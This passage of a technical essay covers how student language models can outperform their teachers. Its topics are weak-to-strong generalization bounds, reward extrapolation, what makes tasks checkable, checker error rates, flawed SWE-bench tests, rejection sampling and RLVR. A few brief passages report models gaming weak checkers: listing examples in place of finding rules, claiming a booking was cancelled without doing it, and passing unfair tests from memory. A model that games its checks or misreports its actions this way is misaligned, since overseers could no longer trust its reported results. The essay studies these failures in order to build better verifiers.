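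The second premise therefore needs correcting, because a student can also surpass its teacher by drawing on its own pre-training, without a checker. Followers benefit from this only if their base models have learned something relevant that the teacher has not, or have learned it more reliably. A follower usually starts with the weaker model, but Burns and colleagues met this condition by making the student much larger than the teacher. They also warn that the students' pre-training text may have included many of the test tasks, or similar ones, which could make the gains look larger than they would be for abilities that no text displays.

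### What disagreement with the teacher reveals

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when such a gain is certain. Their theorem concerns models that predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Let $d(a,b)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

$$d(\text{student},\text{truth})\;\le\; d(\text{teacher},\text{truth})-d(\text{student},\text{teacher}).$$

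The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the misfit, the amount by which the two still disagree after training.

Suppose a taxi costs 2 euros a kilometre. The teacher quotes 3 euros for one kilometre and 4 euros for two. Because of its pre-training, the student can express only fares proportional to distance. The proportional fare closest to the teacher's quotes is 2.20 euros a kilometre, so the student quotes 2.20 and 4.40. The teacher's average squared error is 0.5 and the student's is 0.1. The average squared disagreement between them is 0.4, exactly the difference between their errors.

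If the teacher had quoted 3 and 6 euros instead, its mistake would have been proportional to distance. The student would have copied it perfectly, with no disagreement and no gain. This case corresponds to the teacher that always makes the same error.

The proof rests on geometry. The student picks the allowed set of predictions that lies closest to the teacher's. Expanding the square gives

$$d(\text{teacher},\text{truth})=d(\text{student},\text{truth})+d(\text{student},\text{teacher})+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{truth}-\text{student})(\text{student}-\text{teacher})\big].$$

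If the last term were negative, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving a little toward the truth. But it is already as close to the teacher as it can get, so the term is zero or positive, and the inequality follows.

This argument only works if the student can take that small step. The set of predictions it can express must therefore contain the truth and be convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed predictions is also allowed. The set is convex when a developer trains only the last layer of a network, as is common, but generally not when they train all the layers. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Charikar and colleagues proved a looser version for students that can only approximate the truth from a finite number of examples, with error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of examples grows. In experiments on artificial data and three sets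 of molecular properties, the gain closely matched the misfit.

The requirement that the student can express the truth matters most for ordinary distillation. Suppose the real fare is 2 euros plus 1 euro a kilometre, so the teacher's quotes of 3 and 4 euros are correct. The student still quotes 2.20 and 4.40 and still disagrees with the teacher by 0.4, but now all of that disagreement is the student's error. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit likewise measured how much accuracy the student lost. A developer who sees only that student and teacher disagree can't tell whether the student has improved on the teacher or become less accurate.

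Later theory has extended the result without removing this condition. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) covers other losses, including a KL divergence with the student's distribution as the first argument, as in on-policy distillation. It notes that a student able to represent its teacher exactly will end up identical to it, with no misfit and no guaranteed gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that, in classification, the main limits are the teacher's own quality and the training objective. It advises against training the student for too long on the teacher's labels, which agrees with what Burns and colleagues saw. A language model can represent many teachers when all its layers are trained, so this advice probably matters more in practice than the guarantee.

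### Going further in the direction the teacher moved

A teacher's own history offers another way past it. Suppose a developer has both a teacher and the version of the same model from before its last round of training. Comparing them shows which answers that training made more likely. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, train the student to go further in the same direction, a method they call ExOPD and describe as reward extrapolation. In its ideal form, the student ends up with

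$$p_{\text{student}}(y)\;\propto\; p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda-1}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, this is ordinary on-policy distillation and the student copies the teacher. With $\lambda$ above 1, the student moves past the teacher in the direction that training moved the teacher. If training raised the teacher's share of 49s from 40% to 60%, and lowered 43 from 40% to 30% and 7 from 20% to 10%, then $\lambda=1.25$ gives a student that answers 49 about 65% of the time. But the formula doesn't take into account which answer is right. If training had instead lowered the share of 49s from 70% to 60% and raised 43 from 20% to 30%, the student would answer 49 only about 57% of the time.

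Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make two teachers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one for mathematics and one for code. They then distilled each teacher back into the original model, with $\lambda=1.25$. They also tried a ready-made Qwen3 teacher with 30 billion parameters. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent over four mathematics or three code benchmarks.

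| Task and teacher | Teacher | Ordinary on-policy distillation | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same-size teacher | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Code, same-size teacher | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics, same-size teacher trained for longer | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Code, same-size teacher trained for longer | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| Mathematics, 30-billion teacher, 4-billion student | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
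| Mathematics, 30-billion teacher, 1.7-billion student | 59.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

The students beat same-size teachers, and for mathematics the researchers checked whether this was because the teacher had stopped training too early. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning took the teacher from 46.0% to 46.9%, while 50 steps of ExOPD took the student to 48.0%. With a teacher trained for 1,200 steps, however, the lead in mathematics shrank to 0.3 points, so some of the original gain probably came from finishing the teacher's incomplete training. The lead in code held up better. The researchers chose $\lambda=1.25$ after comparing several values on the same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the results in the first two rows. The smaller students also gained from extrapolation but remained far below the 30-billion-parameter teacher.

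These results are weaker evidence against the second premise than they first appear. The student received no checker verdicts during distillation, but its same-size teachers had been trained with RLVR. The difference between the teacher before and after that training therefore reflects what the checker rewarded, and ExOPD amplifies that difference. Followers who have only a rival's answers also cannot use ExOPD, or on-policy distillation in general.

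All the experiments were in mathematics and code, so the effect of extrapolation on writing is unknown. Even in these fields, it amplified more than accuracy. The students wrote longer answers as $\lambda$ rose, and at 1.5 their training could become unstable and their scores drop. Yang and colleagues suspect that the students had begun to favour tokens that the comparison overrated. A teacher trained to write essays would have learned from ratings by readers or other models. If those ratings favoured a confident tone, as crowd workers' ratings did in 2023, extrapolation would make the student sound even more confident, whether or not its essays improved.

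## What makes a task checkable

Most of the experiments above used mathematics or code because a program can mark the answers, though its accuracy varies even between these two fields. A short program can mark the remainder problem almost perfectly, but a set of tests can mark software only fairly well.

To make this precise, let $r^*(x,y)$ be the verdict that the developer would like to reward: 1 if $y$ is a good answer to question $x$, and 0 if it isn't. A checker $V$ tries to reproduce this verdict,

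$$V(x,y,z)\approx r^*(x,y),$$

where $z$ is anything the developer stored about the question beforehand, such as an answer key or a set of tests. A task is checkable to the extent that people agree on $r^*$, that $V$ seldom departs from it, and that $V$ costs little enough to run on the thousands or millions of attempts that training takes.

### Wei's and Karpathy's conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easier to train on:

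1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, not just to sort them into right and wrong.

In a post that MarketNews reproduced, Karpathy lists three requirements for the environment, the setting in which a model makes its attempts, such as a chess program or a folder of code with its tests. The environment has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning an automatic process can score any attempt.

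The two lists overlap a good deal. "Rewardable" covers objective truth and low noise, although Karpathy asks only for an automatic score, not an accurate one. "Efficient" covers fast and scalable, but it also counts the time the attempt itself takes. If a model ran a small shop for a year, a program could check the bank balance in a second, but the model would still get only one attempt a year. Karpathy's list also includes resettability, which Wei's doesn't, and leaves out continuous reward. Continuous reward is probably the least essential criterion. Contest answers are either right or wrong, and Wei notes that developers can average those results over many examples to get a graded measure.

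### Direct tests and stored answers

The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes tasks by whether the problem itself contains everything the checker needs. It does for Sudoku, where a program can test any completed grid against the rules, and for coding tasks that come with tests. But to check a contest math problem, the program needs a stored answer key, which the post calls privileged information. Without the key, a checker given only the answer "49" to a remainder problem has to compute the remainder itself, so checking is almost as hard as solving.

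Somebody therefore has to do the work of making a key in advance. Wei calls this front-loading, and it explains why checkable tasks aren't readily available. It also limits what a student can do, since nobody can write a key for an unsolved problem. A direct test can score answers even to unsolved problems. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A program can measure any proposed arrangement even though nobody knows the best one.

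The source of the answer key also matters. A key written by contest organisers gives the student information that doesn't come from the teacher. But when the developer builds the key from the teacher's majority answers, as in some of the methods in the last section, the student is still learning to match the teacher.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a student is asked for the last two digits of $7^{2026}$ and reasons that $7^2=49$, so every even power of 7 ends in 49. The rule is false, since $7^4=2401$, but the answer of 49 is right. A checker that compares only final answers will reward the false rule as much as a proof.

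Whether a checker is wrong to accept a correct answer reached through flawed steps depends on what the developer wanted to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, counts this as an error if the intended reward is for valid reasoning. The survey cites a logic benchmark that asks for a rule sorting examples into classes, but whose checker tests only whether each example ends up in the right class. Models trained with this checker learned to list the examples one by one instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

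### Two kinds of checker error

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and $b$ the share of right answers it rejects. On average a right answer then earns a reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$, so the difference that training can learn from is

$$J = 1-a-b.$$

A perfect checker has $J=1$. A checker that accepts 70% of all answers, right or wrong, has $J=0$ and teaches nothing.

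Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A program that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.50. The formula assumes that errors are random among right answers and among wrong answers. Real errors often follow a pattern, which a student can learn to exploit.

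Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used answer checkers on nearly 5,000 correct answers, rewritten in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections, so a student model could lose its reward for writing "49." instead of "49".

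Another checker made the opposite mistake. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in ten thousand, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true answer was 10,000 or more. This error doesn't affect the remainder problem, but it can affect questions about large whole numbers.

Checkers that run a program against tests tend to accept too much, because tests cover only some of the ways a program can go wrong. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. They conclude that whether a checker accepts too much or rejects too much depends more on what it examines and who built it than on its type. Tests that language models write, for example, err mostly by rejecting correct programs.

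People's disagreement about what counts as success limits how accurate any checker can be. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines checkers for models that operate websites. One older checker wrongly accepted at least 45% of failed attempts, and another at least 22%. A better checker reduced that rate to close to zero and agreed with human reviewers as often as they agreed with each other, which is about the most that can be expected.

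### Hard cases

Adding two 900-digit numbers, Wei's example, is a checkable task even though checking a proposed sum takes a person about as much work as adding the numbers again. A computer does the addition in well under a millisecond, so a checker can recompute the answer each time. Training depends on how much computation checking takes, regardless of how much solving takes.

Wei points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A reader can show that an essay contains a mistake by pointing to one, but must check every statement to confirm that it has none. Software could speed this up, but factual accuracy is only part of what makes an essay good. An essay on the Treaty of Versailles can get every date right and still argue badly.

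A diet claim is hard to check for another reason. Whether eating only bison and broccoli improves people's health has an objectively true answer, but Wei notes that finding it would take years, and no one can return the participants to their starting condition. A student model could propose a thousand diets in an hour, but its developer would retire it long before the first result was available for training.

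The conclusion of a long proof is already in the question, so a judge has to check the reasoning instead of matching an answer against a key. Suppose a judge reads a correct proof of 100 steps and wrongly objects to each step 1% of the time, independently. It will raise at least one objection to $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$ of such proofs. A more lenient judge will reject fewer correct proofs but miss more real gaps. Proofs in a formal language avoid most of this because a program can check each step, but somebody has to translate the problem into that language first.

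### When the tests are wrong

Code that comes with tests seems easier to check than these, but only if the tests are right. SWE-bench Verified, until recently the standard test of programming ability, gives a model a problem description from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code without seeing the tests, and succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

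OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a review of 138 of these, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One problem was to write a tool that reads type annotations, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered additional features missing from the description. For example, one description mentioned a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

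OpenAI picked these 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, so they aren't a random sample. Tests that reject correct solutions are one reason for such failures. The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the full 500. This selection also tends to miss problems whose tests accept wrong solutions, because those problems tend to look solved. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that searched for that error directly, in which an automated attacker found a known wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of the problems it sampled.

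OpenAI also found that models could pass some unfair tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, apparently because the project's release notes were in its training data. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken too.

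If three expert reviews per problem left this many flaws in a set of 500, a developer who trains on hundreds of thousands of problems should expect many. Code does provide a signal that is easy to obtain, as the third premise holds, but that signal is noisier than the one from mathematics problems with an answer key.

### Who has the problems

Both lists describe a task but don't cover whether a particular developer can train a model on it. To train with a checker, a developer needs a large supply of problems, each with its own answer key or tests, and often a working environment. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Veritas* that most tasks collected from real-world use come without a checker.

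For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments. Several said a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a complex product such as Slack, for practising office work, can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Interviewees also wanted tasks of the right difficulty, which the model solves at least 2–3% of the time. A follower with a weaker model may therefore need different tasks from the leader's.

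Followers have had less trouble with code, because public software projects contain both problems and tests. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built about 800,000 checkable programming tasks in at least nine languages, partly from bug fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub. *GLM-5* (2026) describes similar pipelines. *daVinci-Env* (2026) published 45,320 environments, which cost more than $891,000 to build, or about $20 each. It found that the trained model kept improving as more were added. That is far below the price of a commissioned task, but this method yields only the kinds of problems found on GitHub. Running the environments also costs money, and *SWE-World* (2026) reports that storing and distributing them holds back academic groups.

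A developer could have a language model write the missing checkers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried this on several kinds of task. In customer service, for example, a checker must check the database to confirm that a booking was cancelled, because a model can claim to have cancelled it without doing so. It must also enforce company rules that the task never states, such as asking the customer to confirm before a refund. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their checkers scored 0.79 against the official verdicts in customer service, but only 0.47 on command-line tasks.

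A trailing laboratory that can't build or buy enough tasks can still copy a stronger model's successful attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories lean more toward supervised fine-tuning than reinforcement learning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. If this one person's impression is right, models trained on a stronger model's outputs could fail to overtake it even in some perfectly checkable fields.

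According to MarketNews, Karpathy now attributes the uneven abilities of language models to how verifiable a task is and how much attention it gets in training. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* links the two, since verifiable fields attract training environments and models therefore improve most in them.

### Verifier's law and its critics

Wei summarizes his argument as verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is" and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

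This fits the record well as a rule of thumb, but it isn't a law like those in physics. Wei gives no unit for verifiability or ease of training, and no way to combine his five properties into one number. His main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, so there are few uncheckable ones for comparison.

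Wei's law also has clear exceptions. Anyone can check the two prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but nobody expects practice to teach a model to find them, because a near miss doesn't show where the right factors are. Wei could reply that this task lacks continuous reward, or that it isn't possible to solve with today's methods. The second reply would make the law hard to refute, because the same could be said of any checkable task that AI fails to solve.

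Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers something closer to a measure, though only of objective truth. It is the share of the uncertainty about the right output $Y$ that the question $X$ removes:

$$R^* = 1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H$ is entropy. If eight answers were equally likely beforehand and the question leaves two, the uncertainty falls from three bits to one and $R^*=2/3$. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if the question settles the answer, as in arithmetic. It is ideally verifiable if missing facts would settle it, as in medical diagnosis, and unverifiable if it depends on taste, as in creative writing. He also compared benchmarks. On most writing benchmarks the best models have bunched together well below the maximum score, whereas the mathematics benchmarks on which they have bunched together show near-perfect scores. This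 is what verifier's law would lead one to expect, but it could also happen because developers put more effort into mathematics.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops. Similarly, it is hard to recognise that a number is the product of exactly two primes without knowing the factors, even though multiplying two large primes is easy. A good practical solution is to require evidence with each answer, such as the factors, and reject answers that lack it. Such a checker never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some right ones.

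Language models show the same variation. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) had models judge each other's solutions and found that contest mathematics, school mathematics, Sudoku and a type of logic puzzle were easier to check than to solve. Other tasks took essentially the same knowledge to check as to solve. Someone who doesn't know a country's capital can't tell whether another person has named it correctly. The objection therefore barely weakens Wei's law, which is about tasks that are easy to check, but it casts doubt on the hope that a weak judge can always supervise a stronger student.

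The table below rates six kinds of task on Wei's properties, on resettability and on supply. The ratings are rough judgments, and they assume that the mathematics comes with an answer key, the code comes with tests, the proofs are in ordinary prose and no language model acts as judge. Essays score badly because readers may never agree on which is best. Research ideas also score badly because, although they often turn out to be right or wrong, the result comes too slowly to train on.

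| | Contest mathematics | Code | Proofs | Medical advice | Essays | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Fast | Yes | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
| Scalable | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Low noise | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Continuous reward | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
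| Large supply with checks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

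## Training only on answers that pass a check

The simplest way to train with a checker is rejection sampling, in which a developer collects many answers to each problem, discards the ones that fail the check and fine-tunes the student on the rest. It works as follows:

1. Sample $K$ answers to each training problem, from the teacher or from the student, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
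2. Run the checker on every answer.
3. Keep the answers that pass.
4. Remove duplicates and, usually, cap the number of answers per problem.
5. Fine-tune the student on what is left.
6. If the student wrote the answers, go back to step 1 with the improved student.

The cap keeps easy problems from crowding out hard ones. With 32 attempts at each, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 right answers, and one it solves 10% of the time yields about 3. A cap of 10 right answers per problem reduces that ratio from about 9:1 to about 3:1.

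The student now learns to match the distribution of the kept answers instead of the teacher's full distribution:

$$p_{\text{kept}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)\,V(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\text{teacher}}(y'\mid x)\,V(x,y')},$$

where $V$ is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. With a perfect checker, the student can pass its teacher because its training data come from the teacher's correct answers, not its average ones. This doesn't guarantee that the student will solve new problems more often than its teacher, since it may simply memorise the solutions it saw.

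### Problems that supply no right answer

If each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.1$ and $K=8$, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 57%, so the developer gets no training answers from 43% of such problems. Raising $K$ to 32 brings the chance to 97%. But if $p=0.01$, 32 attempts give only a 28% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts.

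A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get one right answer, so a strong teacher is most useful on problems that the student almost never solves. If a follower's own model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a rival's model solves it three times in ten, the follower needs about a thousand attempts per right answer with its own model and about three with the rival's.

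### Wrong answers that pass

Let $a$ again be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $b$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{share of kept answers that are right}=\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}.$$

The table assumes that the checker accepts every right answer, so $b=0$.

| Chance that one attempt is right | At least one right in 8 attempts | Kept answers that are right, if 5% of wrong ones pass | If 20% of wrong ones pass |
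|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 97% | 88% |
| 10% | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 8% | 17% | 5% |

A checker that passes 20% of wrong answers is good enough for easy problems. On hard problems, most of the answers it keeps are wrong because so many were wrong to begin with. At the error rates Gupta and Joshi reported for a language-model judge, only 22% of the kept answers would be right on problems the teacher solves 10% of the time. So a noisy judge can't simply replace a checker on hard problems.

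Since 22% is still more than 10%, a developer might be able to repeat the process until nearly all the answers were right, depending on the kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose the judge passes every right answer and a random 20% of wrong ones, and the student copies the kept answers exactly. Starting from 10%, the student is right 36% of the time after one round, 74% after two and 93% after three. But if the judge always passes the same wrong answers, such as those that use one plausible false theorem, the student's accuracy stays at 36%, because after the first round it gives only answers that the judge accepts and later rounds remove nothing.

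### From STaR to ReST-EM

The first influential version of this method for language models needed no separate teacher. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write one worked solution to each training problem. They kept the solutions that reached the right final answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process with the new model until its scores stopped rising.

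On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with only a few worked examples. STaR raised this to 68.8%, while a copy fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning scored 60.0%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-J scored 3.1% with worked examples, 10.1% with STaR and 5.8% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning.

To help the model learn from problems it had failed, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer to each as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on the reasoning with the hint removed. The hints raised its CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K they added only 0.6 points, and the final model had trained on fewer than 29% of the problems.

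Repeating the process can let a model solve harder problems. When GPT-J learned to add without hints, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. But a model has to be able to solve some problems at the start, and the older GPT-2 couldn't start improving this way even on arithmetic.

Right answers from wrong reasoning are especially likely on CommonsenseQA because each question has five choices, so a model that reasons badly still picks the right one about a fifth of the time. If the aim is sound reasoning, checking the answer works like the checker in the table's last column.

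In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled far more answers. They fine-tuned several of Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions and had each model solve every training question 100 times. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a miscalculated equation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original models on both the human-written and the kept solutions. In another experiment, they pooled the kept solutions of four models. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K's test questions that each model answered correctly.

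| Model | Human-written solutions only | Plus its own kept solutions | Plus all four models' kept solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | 41.6 | 47.5 | 50.3 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 43.0 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 |

The models in the first column of scores were the teachers for the pooled data. Three of the four students beat the best teacher, though one did so by only 0.3 points, which is too small a margin to be meaningful. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 student showed the clearest gain, beating that teacher, its own earlier version, by 5.4 points.

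In a single attempt, the student did not beat its teacher's majority answer over 100 attempts, which was right 61.7% of the time. As with the students that learned from majority answers, much of its gain came from learning to do in one attempt what its teacher could do in many. But majority voting raised the student's accuracy to 69.1%, so it was also better than its teacher when both used voting.

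The number of distinct correct solutions mattered more than the total number of correct ones. The smallest model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, but only about 5 with distinct equations, and keeping the duplicates made little difference to scores. A 33-billion-parameter LLaMA produced 89 correct solutions per question but fewer than 3 distinct ones, and training on them did not improve its score (54.5%, against 54.6% before). The researchers think the model had largely memorised the human-written solutions.

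Larger models did gain in *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), which used harder problems and several rounds of training. Its method, ReST-EM, sampled 32 answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. It kept at most 10 correct answers per problem. The large version of Google's PaLM 2 gained 6.34 points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS, more than it gained from training on human-written solutions.

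Training on human-written solutions gave worse results than training on the model's own, even when both sets covered the same 5,000 or so questions with one solution each. The researchers suggest that the model's own solutions were easier to learn from because they were closer to what it would naturally write.

Repeated rounds helped on MATH, where three rounds took the model to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many attempts per problem reached 40.3%. On APPS, which has fewer problems, scores on the test questions fell in the second round while scores on the training questions kept rising. The model was memorising the training questions, which can happen even with better training data.

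The untrained model's majority answer over 64 attempts was right on 44.0% of MATH questions, again higher than the trained model's accuracy with one attempt. Singh and colleagues also found the largest gains on questions that the original model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. This is expected, since easier questions leave little room for improvement and harder ones yield few right answers to train on. About a third of the MATH training problems yielded none.

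A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's solutions that passed the check than from its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the training problems. In early experiments, the researchers tried STaR's hints but dropped them because they led to many more solutions with the right answer but the wrong reasoning.

### Rejection sampling in followers' recipes

Followers can apply the same filter to answers from a stronger company's model. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes this as a common way to train models in mathematics. A teacher model such as GPT-4 writes perhaps ten solutions to each problem, and the developer discards those that don't reach the known answer.

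According to Lambert, the developers of recent Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 start with an early round of fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, then generate more data and filter it with "something like rejection sampling." Lambert is an informed outsider and does not speak for the companies.

A stronger teacher may not be necessary. The blogger beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks frontier models' answers mostly serve to get training started. Without them, a developer could repeatedly sample its own model's answers, keep the best and fine-tune on those, which beren says works "perfectly fine" but wastes some computing power. STaR and ReST-EM support this when the model already solves some of the problems. When it solves almost none, the $1/p$ rule implies that the method wastes far more computing power.

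### When filtering made no difference

Filtering a teacher's answers should produce a better student if right answers are better training data than wrong ones. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OpenThoughts* while building a public training dataset for reasoning models. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied various filters, and drew 31,600 answers from what each filter left. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of these sets and on all 63,200 answers. The table gives the average score in per cent over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

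| Training answers | Mathematics questions | Code questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200, unfiltered | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Answers that agreed with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

Neither correctness filter beat training on all the answers. Compared with a random half containing the same number of answers, both did slightly better for code and slightly worse for mathematics and science. Changing the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B, a smaller Qwen model with lower scores on several benchmarks, had a larger effect, raising the average by 2.6 points for mathematics. Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe, and their 7-billion-parameter model was still the best of its size among those with public training data.

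These results don't show that checkers are useless, because neither filter in the table was a checker. One relied on a small language model's judgment and the other on R1's most common answer. R1 may also have been right on most of these questions already. If it was right 90% of the time, a judge with the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey would raise the share of right answers only to 96%.

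Filtering can also remove the most useful questions. Guha and colleagues found that choosing mathematics questions that drew long answers, a rough sign of difficulty, raised the average from 35.2% to 41.9%. A correctness filter probably favors easier questions, because fewer answers to hard ones pass. It also discards long solutions that go wrong near the end, which still contain many good steps for a weak student to copy.

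Their experiments with an earlier dataset did involve known answers and tests, and the effect of filtering depended on the student's size. Filtering lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student from 45.0% to 41.9%, but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1% to 64.5%. This is probably because a student far below its teacher benefits from almost any of the teacher's work, whereas a stronger student is harmed more by copying its mistakes. With only one comparison at each size, the evidence is suggestive at best. But it fits the theory that filtering matters most for students near the teacher's level, and the experiments in the table used only students well below it.

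Stricter checking can also make a model worse. When the researchers filtered the same dataset again with a program that compared answers by fixed rules, it shrank from 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the resulting model scored 22.7% on AIME 2025, down from 44.0%. Some of that drop may come from having less data. A model trained on code filtered with tests written by GPT-4o-mini also scored lower on all three programming benchmarks than one trained on a random sample of the same size.

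If the teacher solves a hard problem only 10% of the time, even a perfect filter discards nine in ten attempts, although the student could learn what to avoid from each of them. V-STaR, a later method described in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), also uses the wrong solutions, and so does reinforcement learning.

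## Reinforcement learning against a checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student answers a problem several times, a checker scores each answer, and an update makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The updated student then repeats the process on more problems, for hundreds or thousands of cycles.

Training pushes up the student's expected score,

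$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[V(x,y)\big],$$

where $V$ is again 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The teacher doesn't appear in this formula. In the remainder problem, distillation favoured an exact copy of the teacher over a more accurate student. Under RLVR the better student scores 0.9 and the copy 0.6, so training no longer pulls the student back to the teacher's level.

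### One group of eight

A widely used version of this method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The student writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and GRPO converts their scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

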